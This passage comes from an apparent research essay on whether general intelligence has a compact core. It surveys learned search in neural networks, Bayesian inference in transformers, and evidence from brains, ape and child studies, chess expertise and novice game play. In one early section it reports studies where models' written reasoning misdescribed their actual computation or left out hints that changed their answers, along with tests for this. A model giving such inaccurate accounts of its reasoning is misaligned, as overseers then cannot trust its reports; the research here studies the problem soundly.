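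A model that proposes options in writing, evaluates them and returns to earlier ones is searching, even by Vendrov's definition. The search is very selective, because a long chain of thought may contain only a few dozen attempts, far fewer than the positions AlphaZero examines for a single move. Its success depends mostly on proposing good attempts, which happens inside the network. Nobody specified when the model should backtrack or what it should try next, as programmers do when they add a tree search from outside.

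This conclusion assumes that the text is part of the computation, which isn't always true. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but they had found a different process inside it. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and R1 only 39%.

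A model could write "let me try another approach" when its internal state had already determined its answer. Researchers can test for this by cutting the written reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written search probably contributed little. In a 2023 Anthropic study, these edits affected the answers much more on some tasks than on others.

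The text is harder to dismiss when a problem takes more steps than the network can perform at once. The model then has to write its intermediate results in the text in some form, because it has nowhere else to store them. A strong model might solve the number puzzle immediately and write out attempts it didn't need, but in a proof that takes pages of trial and error, the attempts probably help the model find the proof, even if the text leaves out some of the reasons for them.

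### From narrow planning to general search

A search that can accept any goal must take the goal as an input. *Searching for Search* therefore suggests looking for one part of the network that searches and a separate part that supplies the goal. Some researchers hope to make AI safer by changing the goal of such a search. None of the experiments on chess, Sokoban or rhymes has found this division for a broad range of goals.

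Leela has no input for a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible or getting a knight to the corner. The Sokoban network is a little more flexible, because the targets are in different places in every level and the same weights can extend a path to any of them. But its plans are paths across a grid, so it couldn't use them to schedule deliveries. Claude 3.5 Haiku could be made to end its line with "green" instead of the word it had planned, but the researchers have not shown that the same mechanism plans anything other than text.

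Reasoning models behave much more like general-purpose searchers, since people can give them almost any goal in words and often get a sensible plan. This meets Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search, at least for problems where it works. But this behaviour doesn't show whether one procedure produces all the plans or the model has learned separately how people plan journeys, proofs and software projects, because both could produce similar text on familiar subjects.

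To test whether a network has learned a general search, researchers could train it on many goals in the same environment while holding some goals back. They would then locate the signals that represent its current goal and replace them with signals for one of the held-back goals. A network with a general search should make a competent plan for the new goal straight away, whereas one with separate heuristics for each goal should fail or fall back on a familiar plan. The new goals would have to require different early steps from the old ones, because otherwise a familiar plan might succeed by luck.

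That would still only establish general search within one environment. To test whether the same search mechanism works more widely, researchers could disable the same component while a model plans a journey, a proof and a timetable. If all three plans failed but the model could still recall facts and answer one-step questions, the component would be a good candidate for a shared planner. If each plan depended on different components, that would favour the heuristics-only account.

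The most direct test of Wentworth's proposal would be to see whether a system can produce new heuristics. Nathan Helm-Burger suggested something like this in a comment on Wentworth's essay. Researchers could invent games with randomly generated rules, each with a hidden bottleneck like the courier's bridge, and give a model the rules but no practice. A system that relaxes problems should identify the bottleneck early and plan around it, even when it looks nothing like a bridge. Cruz proposes a smaller step, testing whether Leela's look-ahead still works when the rules of chess change slightly.

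## Do trained networks learn Bayesian inference?

A network that searches has to represent its options in some form, so researchers can look for those representations. Bayesian inference is harder to identify, because a system can give the same answers as Bayesian inference without representing any hypotheses.

In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something at least roughly Bayesian. If he is right, every capable network has some Bayesian structure, whether or not its designers planned it.

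### A claim about results or about mechanism?

Yudkowsky's argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a mind starts with no idea which of 1,024 boxes holds a coin and later knows the right box. It has gained 10 bits of mutual information with the world, since 1,024 is $2^{10}$. Yudkowsky argues that the mind must have encountered evidence and, at least sometimes, updated in the direction Bayes' rule requires. He compares a mind that became accurate without evidence to a perpetual motion machine.

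This is convincing as a claim about results, but it is only weak evidence about the mechanism that produces them. Natural selection can also match Bayes' rule, even though it doesn't require organisms to have beliefs about genes. If 10% of the beetles in a population carry a gene and leave twice as many offspring as the rest, the gene's share in the next generation is $0.2/(0.2 + 0.9)$, or about 18%. Bayes' rule gives the same number for a hypothesis with a prior of 10% that makes the evidence twice as likely as its rivals do.

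Yudkowsky allows for such cases. He accepts that we may see the Bayesian structure of a process only when we look at it together with the processes around it, and that knowing a kind of thinking is Bayesian is of little use without knowing how it is Bayesian. He defends Bayes' rule as a law that successful minds obey. This is close to the claim that Bayes' rule only describes what good reasoners do.

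A coin shows the difference between Bayesian results and a Bayesian mechanism. Suppose the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. It lands heads 8 times in 10 throws. An explicit Bayesian program weights every possible bias $\theta$ by how well it predicts these throws, and averages:

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^8 (1-\theta)^2 \, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^8 (1-\theta)^2 \, d\theta} = \frac{8+1}{10+2} = 0.75$$

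A simpler program counts heads and throws, adds 1 to the heads and 2 to the throws, and divides the first total by the second. It gives the same answer as the Bayesian program after every sequence of throws, although it represents no hypotheses about the coin.

The programs give different answers once the prior changes. Suppose the coin comes from a box in which half the coins are fair and the other half land heads 90% of the time. Given this prior, the explicit program calculates that the coin is 82% likely to be biased and that the next throw is 83% likely to be heads. The counter still gives 75%. Researchers therefore have to change the problem or look inside the network to find out whether it performs inference.

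### Why training favours Bayesian answers

Training a network to predict pushes it towards Bayesian answers, even if nobody intends this. Suppose a training program simulates millions of coins, each with a probability of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It throws each coin 11 times and has the network predict the last throw from the first ten. Among the coins that landed heads 8 times in 10, 75% land heads next. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome. If the network assigns probability $q$ to heads for these coins, its average penalty is $-0.75 \ln q - 0.25 \ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at the Bayesian answer, $q = 0.75$. Predicting 0.8, the share of heads so far, gives an average penalty of 0.570 instead of 0.562.

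Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, give the general version. Let $t$ be a task, $S$ a set of examples from it, $x$ a new input, $y$ the right answer and $q$ the network's prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, S)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, S)\big)\Big] + \text{constant}$$

$$\text{where} \quad p(y \mid x, S) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\,p(t \mid S)$$

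The left side is the average penalty in training. On the right, $p$ is the Bayesian prediction, which averages over all tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The divergence $D$ is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the network gives the Bayesian prediction, with the frequency of each task in training as the prior.

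The derivation assumes that the network can represent the right answers and that training finds them. It applies only to situations that occur in training, because errors elsewhere don't affect the training loss. It also holds for any kind of predictor, including the counter or an enormous table of answers. Any system that predicts its training tasks almost as well as possible must be nearly Bayesian on them, so we learn very little about how a system works from finding that its predictions are nearly Bayesian.

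### Networks that learn a prior from samples

Müller and colleagues turned this result into a practical method, a form of amortised inference. They choose a prior from which a program can draw artificial datasets, and train a transformer to predict hidden values in those datasets. The network can then make predictions about a real dataset in one pass, without further training.

The researchers first tested the network on Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth curves that allow an exact calculation. Its predictions and margins of error were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The researchers then made the smoothness and scale of the curves uncertain too, which rules out an exact calculation. The network came closer to the right predictions than two standard approximations. It was over 200 times as fast as one of them and at least 1,000 times as fast as the other, a form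 of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The researchers also built some knowledge into the network by leaving out the part of the transformer that records the position of each input, so the order of the examples can't affect the predictions.

In 2025 several of the same researchers published a new version of TabPFN, a network of this kind for tables of data such as medical records. They trained it on millions of artificial tables, which a program generated from random cause-and-effect relationships. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed earlier methods. In one comparison, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest competing methods did after four hours of tuning. So a network can learn inference from artificial data and use it on real problems, but only because people designed the artificial tables to resemble real ones in the ways that matter.

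More recent experiments confirm that the match can be close. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a transformer with the exact Bayesian method on problems where even that method made sizeable errors, so the network couldn't match it just by getting everything right. The transformer's predictions differed from the exact method's by much less than those errors. However, these problems had at most ten possible sources for the data. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that the Bayesian answer becomes harder for transformers to approximate as the numbers of possible sources and variables increase. This is expected if inference is intractable in general.

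The most ambitious prior for this method is the one used in Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) ran programs on a universal Turing machine and trained networks to predict the output. They concluded that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data. But Solomonoff induction is incomputable, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an argument by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of its optimality properties. A network trained this way might still predict well, but it wouldn't have those properties.

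### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Given the examples "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although "a physicist" would also be true.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this ability to the structure of ordinary documents. A document usually keeps to one subject and format, which they call its concept. A model that works out the concept from the opening text predicts the rest of the document better, and it can use the same skill to work out what the examples in a prompt have in common.

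Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of professions is nine times as common as a list of nationalities, and that each example is 50 times as probable in a list of nationalities as in a list of professions. After one example, the odds are 50 to 9 in favour of nationalities, and after two they are 2,500 to 9, or about 280 to 1. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's answer approaches the best possible one as examples accumulate, if the evidence in each example outweighs the confusion from prompts not looking like normal documents.

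They tested the idea on small networks trained on 1,000 artificial documents, which a program generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when all the training documents had the same concept, and when the training text was random. It also failed when the prompt came from a concept that had not appeared in training, so the examples could only help the networks recognise concepts they already knew.

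Other networks have done better on new tasks. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to infer hidden linear formulas from examples. Networks trained on few formulas behaved like a Bayesian who considers only those formulas, and they failed on new ones. With enough formulas in the training data, they could also infer new ones, like a Bayesian who considers every possible formula. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes similar success with kinds of function that were not in the training data.

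Raventós's training data still contained a finite number of formulas, so by the derivation above the network should have considered only those. Departing from the Bayesian answer for its training data made the network more capable. One can still call it Bayesian with a broader prior, but that prior didn't come from the training data alone. The network's tendency to learn some solutions over others must have helped produce it.

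### Belief states inside the network

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for beliefs inside transformers instead of comparing answers. Their simplest example is a machine that repeatedly prints a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer knows this pattern but not where in it the machine starts. If the first bit is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that happened to be 1 (probability 1/6), so the fixed 1 is twice as likely. If the next bit is also a 1, it must be the random bit, and a 0 will follow.

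Different beliefs can lead to the same forecast for the next bit. After 01, the next bit is the random one. After 10, it is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The chance of a 1 is 50% in both cases, but the forecasts for later bits differ. After 01, the bit after next is certain to be a 0.

Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on a less predictable process with three hidden states. An observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For this process, the beliefs that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. They used linear regression to translate the 64 numbers in the network's final internal state into beliefs, and found the same fractal.

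The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers fitted the translation to a fifth of the data, it also worked on the rest. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so it was not just an artifact of the regression.

In another process, every third bit shows whether the two random bits before it differ. An ideal observer can have 36 different beliefs here, and many of them give the same forecast for the next bit, so a network that stored only forecasts would merge them. The distances between the trained network's internal representations matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than the distances between forecasts ($R^2 = 0.31$).

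This is better evidence of a Bayesian mechanism than matching answers, though researchers may be able to read a signal that the network doesn't use. The evidence also covers only part of the problem, because the network is updating its beliefs about the current state of a process whose rules it has already learned through long training.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that when parts of small transformers were switched off, one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. The paper suggests that this head sets up a set of hypotheses, which later layers narrow down by elimination. On a task with hidden states, the network's uncertainty matched the exact Bayesian value almost perfectly for sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training. The error grew smoothly at 30 and 50 steps. The paper takes the lack of a jump after step 20 as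 a sign that the network had learned a procedure it can repeat, although the growing error shows that the procedure is only approximate.

Coppola (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, arguing that every transformer of a certain type performs belief propagation, a method of inference in which variables repeatedly exchange messages about their probabilities. His proof covers any weights, including random ones. But a transformer with random weights produces nonsense, so if it also performs belief propagation, the explanation for a trained transformer's capability would have to be in its weights, not in belief propagation.

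### Failed consistency tests

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on tidy artificial data. Tests on large language models have been less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that doesn't require looking inside the model.

The counter from the coin example shows how the test works. After 8 heads in 10 throws, it predicts heads with a probability of 75%. Suppose it now invents the next throw, drawing heads with that probability, and adds the result to its counts. Its prediction rises to 10/13 if the invented throw is heads and falls to 9/13 if it is tails. On average, it is

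$$0.75 \times \tfrac{10}{13} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{9}{13} = 0.75$$

which is the same as before. An invented throw contains no information about the coin, so it should not change the prediction on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Every predictor that treats the order of the throws as irrelevant has it. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, such a predictor also gives the same answers as a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias. The counter passes this test too, so passing it says nothing about mechanism, but failing it would rule out this kind of Bayesian.

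Falck and colleagues gave several models the results of 50 coin throws and had them generate more. Most models passed when they generated 25 throws, although GPT-4 failed on two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. Nearly all the models failed when the data were numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a made-up list of patients with symptoms and diagnoses. In a separate test, the uncertainty of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 shrank more slowly than it should have as evidence accumulated.

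Some of this may come from occasional lapses. If a model has a 0.5% chance of lapsing at each throw, it will lapse at least once in 12% of runs of 25 throws and 39% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues therefore put more weight on the short runs.

They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. That goes slightly too far, because a Bayesian can believe that the order matters. A model trained on text might reasonably give some probability to a trend in the throws, or to a person having made them up, and its predictions for the next throw and for a much later one could then differ. The same defence applies to the networks of Xie and colleagues, whose accuracy changed by 10 to 40 percentage points when the same four examples came in a different order. Order does matter in almost all text, but this defence weakens the claim that the networks are Bayesian, because it relies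 on choosing the prior after seeing the results.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Ritwik Gupta and colleagues examined language models' priors separately from their updating. The models often started with a poor prior, such as an unjustified preference for heads, but then revised it roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the models' errors came from the prior.

### Teaching language models to update

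On a more realistic task, models had trouble with the updating itself. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended flights to simulated customers. In each of five rounds, the model picked one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and was then told which one the customer preferred. There were only 624 possible customers, so an ordinary program could start with all of them equally likely and apply Bayes' rule exactly after each choice.

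This program recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Human participants, who made recommendations for only some of the customers, improved from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often relied on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Newer reasoning models might do better, since they can list the possible preferences and rule out those that don't fit.

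Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models to copy either an assistant that always knew the right flight or the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. The table gives their accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
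| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

Training on the Bayesian program's guesses improved the models more than training on the right answers, probably because nobody could know the right answer after one round, while the guesses show what to conclude from limited evidence. The improvement carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products online, the latter being too complex for an exact Bayesian program. So the models had learned a way of updating that works beyond flights. But all these tasks involve inferring preferences from choices, and a test on something like medical diagnosis would better show how general the skill is.

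A network that learns to update still depends on its prior. The title of *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) includes this qualification.

### How much capability does Bayesian updating explain?

Two networks can both give exact Bayesian answers and still differ greatly in what they can do. Suppose each example in a prompt provides two bits of evidence about the task. A network with a uniform prior over 1,024 tasks needs about five examples to identify the right one, while a network with a uniform prior over all 1,000-bit programs needs about 500. Both apply Bayes' rule exactly, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the prior.

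The networks' success in these experiments also depended on what they had learned beforehand. The small networks of Xie and colleagues succeeded on concepts from their training and failed on others, although the architecture and training procedure were the same. TabPFN needed training on artificial tables that resemble real ones. Calling these networks Bayesian doesn't explain where they succeed unless one also describes their priors.

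But in the flight experiment, the models Qiu and colleagues tested did little better than chance, even though they already had the concepts of price and stopover. After Gemma learned to update, its accuracy roughly doubled. This counts in favour of general methods, because it shows that a system can have the relevant knowledge but lack a method for using it.

But the same models could already write programs, translate and answer questions on a wide range of subjects. If Bayesian updating were the core of general intelligence, poor updating should have made them worse at almost everything. GPT-4, the most capable model in the coin tests, did worse on short runs than most of the others. Falck and colleagues suggest that the additional training to follow instructions may be responsible.

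Language models may update well on ordinary text, which they have trained on extensively, and fail only on unfamiliar tasks. If so, their skill is not the general method that the compact core is supposed to be, because it works mainly on familiar material.

The prior comes from training, which adjusts weights without listing hypotheses, but the results may still be roughly Bayesian. In 2021 Chris Mingard and colleagues found a strong correlation between how often training produced a particular function and the posterior probability Bayes' rule gives that function, using a prior based on how often random weights produce it. This supports Yudkowsky's law, but the law would also hold for a network whose architecture gave it a useless prior.

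Bayesian inference might also lead to learned search. In a comment on Wentworth's essay about general-purpose search, Daniel Murfet asked whether some principle of Bayesian statistics makes general search algorithms dominate the posterior when the data are sufficiently varied. If so, a good enough approximation to Bayesian inference would produce search algorithms without anyone building them in. It would still need data from many kinds of problems, because a narrow heuristic can fit narrow data as well as general search can.

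## What do human and animal minds suggest?

People are the standard example of general intelligence, and no one programmed it into them. Those who believe intelligence has a compact core point out that little of the brain's design seems specific to any subject, while others stress content because people learn much of what they can do from one another.

### The brain as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that AI researchers have yet to discover. His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. With this one design, people invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which had an obvious counterpart on the African savannah. People who practise operating a new kind of remote-controlled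 robot also get much better within hours, without anyone redesigning their brains.

Byrnes adds that the genome is small and that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, so it holds at most 775 megabytes. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections. The genome is too small to specify each one, so most of the detailed wiring must come from general rules of growth, from chance and from learning.

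This is a strong argument against the idea that people can do physics because evolution gave them a physics module, but it is weaker evidence that the core is short. Biologists estimate that roughly a tenth of the genome affects how the body works. That is about 80 megabytes, thousands of times the size of a simple tree-search program, which leaves room for many specialised mechanisms. Since Byrnes's core is a learning algorithm, an adult's abilities would also depend on what the algorithm had learned.

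Byrnes concedes that nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories disagree about what its layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. He infers that an important algorithm remains undiscovered, and notes that simple ideas such as wheels on suitcases have also taken people surprisingly long to find. But the cortex might use something close to the methods that already train neural networks, in a form that nobody has recognised. The brain proves that a physical system can be generally intelligent, but it doesn't settle whether existing methods lack an important algorithm or, if they do, whether that algorithm is simple.

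People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on memory tests and visual puzzles, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this $g$. A single core could explain these correlations, but so could many small mechanisms if the tests draw on overlapping sets of them, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker compares $g$ to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may also be better fencers on average, he argues, but we learn nothing from that about how bodies work. Aaronson replies that a 19th-century sceptic could have found it just as absurd that one device would play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. His example shows that one mechanism can support very different abilities, though not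 that human intelligence works this way.

### How uniform is the cortex?

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that areas do different jobs because they have different inputs and outputs. Most of the cortex does look similar under a microscope, with about six layers of cells and much the same types of neuron.

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this idea by rewiring newborn ferrets so that signals from the eye went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The laboratory also trained rewired ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. In 2000 it reported that they went to the light spout when shown a light, even when only the rewired cortex could process it.

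Something similar seems to happen in people. When blind people read Braille, the brain areas that sighted people use for vision become active, and magnetic pulses that disrupt these areas cause reading errors. One woman, blind from birth, could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged both sides of her visual cortex, although she could still feel the dots.

But the ferrets' rewired cortex had a less orderly map of angles than a normal visual cortex, and their vision through it was less sharp. So the auditory cortex was not fully interchangeable with the visual cortex. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that in many famous cases of reorganisation, including these, the brain strengthens abilities an area already had rather than giving it a new function. Cortical areas also differ in structure. The motor cortex, for example, has hardly any of the layer that receives most of the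 sensory input in other areas.

The cortex also depends on other parts of the brain. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex, to treat his epilepsy. Molaison kept his intelligence and his older knowledge, but could hardly form any lasting memories of new facts or events. So even if the cortex has a single algorithm, that algorithm isn't a complete learning system.

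The cortex's uniformity also can't explain why people differ from other animals, because mice and cats have a six-layered cortex too. If little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, chimpanzees probably have nearly the same algorithm, yet they have no science. A human cortex has more than twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, so size may matter. The other obvious difference is what people learn from each other.

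### Knowledge that accumulates

Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Brains have changed little since then, while knowledge has grown enormously. Each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds a little, so people today can use calculus without being cleverer than people who lived before it was invented.

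To illustrate how much people rely on this stock of knowledge, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably, partly on the seeds of a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to make nardoo flour but skipped some of the traditional preparation, which probably left in a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They ate large amounts of it and still wasted away. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had ordinary human brains and a strong reason to think hard, but that didn't make up for not knowing how to prepare the plant.

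On this account, a large gap in achievement does not require a new algorithm. In the discussion under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, cfoster0 argued that other animals also remember, pursue goals and form abstractions, but lack language, so each has to discover almost everything itself. Ruthenis, who believes that general intelligence has a sharp threshold, answered that language is useful only to a mind that can plan with entirely new concepts. He accepted that people with modern brains hunted and gathered for thousands of years, which he explained by saying that a mind has to grow into its general ability.

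Another commenter asked why so few species have much culture if ordinary animal learning is enough to produce it. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children had often copied others or received help from them.

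So people probably have some inborn advantage, but it may be in learning from others rather than in planning or inference. Such an ability would be a general method, since it works for cooking as well as for mathematics. Unlike the compact core, it produces very little without a community that already knows something.

### Comparing children with apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether the human advantage is general or social. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. As Tomasello and Moll (2010) explain, if people simply had more computing power and general intelligence, the children should have beaten the apes by a similar margin on every kind of task.

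| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical (space, quantities, causes) | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social (learning by watching, communication, reading intentions) | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

In the physical tasks, the children were better at following a hidden reward and at judging causes before acting, while the chimpanzees were better at adding up quantities and using a stick to get food. In the social tasks, the children did better on five of the six. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have specialized social skills that let them learn what their group knows, and that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

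The equal physical scores are less informative than they look. *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (Mongabay, 2007) reports that the researchers chose children of that age because their physical skills are about the same as chimpanzees'. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so children who know as much at two and a half may simply learn faster about everything. In 2014, Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children and apes of the same ages. The children and apes performed similarly on physical tasks at two, but the children were ahead by four. Either a better general learning algorithm or two more years of language and teaching would explain this.

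The social result has problems of its own. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, point out that this study and others like it compare captive apes, tested in cages, with children who have spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over. The groups also differed in age, recruitment and parts of the procedure. In an earlier study of pointing, the only two apes raised in a human environment did about as well as the children, but the researchers averaged their scores with the other apes' scores. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues gave similar tests to a small group of apes that people had raised with a great deal of communication, and these apes scored close to the children in Herrmann's study.

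If upbringing accounts for much of the social gap, that counts against an inborn social module, but it also shows how much experience can add to the same brain. The comparison is good evidence that two-year-olds don't have a uniform advantage over apes. It can't show whether children have a new algorithm or a faster version of an old one, because apes and children have never grown up with all the same experiences.

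### What chess masters know

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters considered about as many moves as weaker tournament players and looked about as far ahead, but they tended to notice the good moves early and chose better moves.

De Groot then showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters placed about 93% of the pieces correctly, and ordinary club players about half. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated this in 1973 with a master, a good club player and a beginner, and added boards with the pieces in random places. After five seconds with a real position of about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. With random positions, all three placed only three or four. The master therefore did better on real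 positions because he recognised groups of pieces he had seen many times before, not because his memory was better in general. Newell and Simon's estimate of how many patterns a master knows came from this work.

Later research corrected both findings. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon combined the results of 13 studies and found that masters do remember random positions slightly better than the weakest players, recalling about 5.5 pieces against 2.6. This fits the original explanation, since even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will find more of them.

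More importantly, Neil Charness found in 1981 that stronger chess players do look further ahead, by about half a move on average for every 200 rating points, counting each player's turn as a move. De Groot's positions may have needed too little calculation to show this. In 2023 Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported that people playing a four-in-a-row game searched more deeply as they gained experience. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) write in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* that experts' specialised knowledge lets them search deeper than novices, or get the same results without searching deeper.

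In 2004 Bruce Burns found that players' results in fast chess, where they have less than 5% of the usual time, accounted for up to 81% of the differences in their ratings. Fast chess leaves little time to search, so most of the difference between players probably comes from what they recognise. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's network is strong without search and much stronger with it. But experts have had years of practice, so they are the wrong people to study for signs of a planner that works without practice.

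### Playing a game for the first time

Ruthenis tries to isolate such a planner with the example of someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe and works out a strategy from the rules. Counting lines gives part of that strategy. The centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of an edge on two, so a player who counts them will value the centre without having played a game. Whether people actually approach new games this way is a separate question.

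*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the players. In most of the games, players take turns placing pieces and try to complete a row. The researchers varied the size of the board, the length of the row and other rules. In some games only diagonal rows counted, and in others the player who completed a row lost.

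Their model of a novice looks just one move ahead. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, each possible move gets the score

$$V = 2^{\,1-d} + 2^{\,n_1} + 2^{\,n_2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the centre of the board, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $n_1$ is the length of the longest open row the move would give the player, and $n_2$ is the length of the longest row it would deny the opponent, minus a half. Moves that win or prevent an immediate loss score slightly higher. The model picks a move at random, but is much more likely to pick one with a higher score. Suppose four in a row wins and two possible moves are both halfway to the edge. A move that extends the player's row to three and denies the opponent a row of two scores 12.2. A move that starts a new row and denies the opponent a row of three scores 9.1. The model picks the first about 24 times as often as the second.

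The model estimates whether a game is fair by simulating a handful of matches between two such players. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and estimated the chances of each result before playing. The table shows how much of the variation in their average estimates each model explained. The estimates were not fully consistent, so even a perfect model could explain only about 82% of this variation.

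| Model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| One move ahead, general heuristics | 81% |
| About five moves ahead, more refined heuristics | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 60% |
| Random moves | 47% |

Another 302 people played some of the games against each other, once each. The one-move model described their choices better than the deeper model or random play in about 90% of the games. So people can play sensibly from the rules alone, as Ruthenis said, but they seem to do it with very little search.

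The same short procedure works for more than a hundred games, which counts in favour of a general method. But its heuristics are about rows, blocking and the centre, which are familiar to anyone who has played tic-tac-toe. The model fitted less well for some unusual games, such as those in which completing a row loses. Collins and colleagues say that their games are new only within a familiar genre, and that they don't know whether the heuristics would carry over to chess or entirely different games.

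*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* raises the same doubt about language models. Ruthenis says that a model's success at a new game proves little, because the game may be close to ones the model already knows. But someone who forgets tic-tac-toe still remembers every other game and the ideas of a turn, an opponent and a threat, so by his own standard the tic-tac-toe example doesn't show that a planner can work with entirely new concepts.

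Computers can also play from rules alone. Researchers in general game playing write programs that are given a formal description of a new game. IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to play by any rules* says that the first generation of these programs concentrated on maximising the number of moves available to them. That heuristic needs no knowledge of the particular game, but programmers had to think of it, whereas people find their own heuristics, at least in games like those they know.

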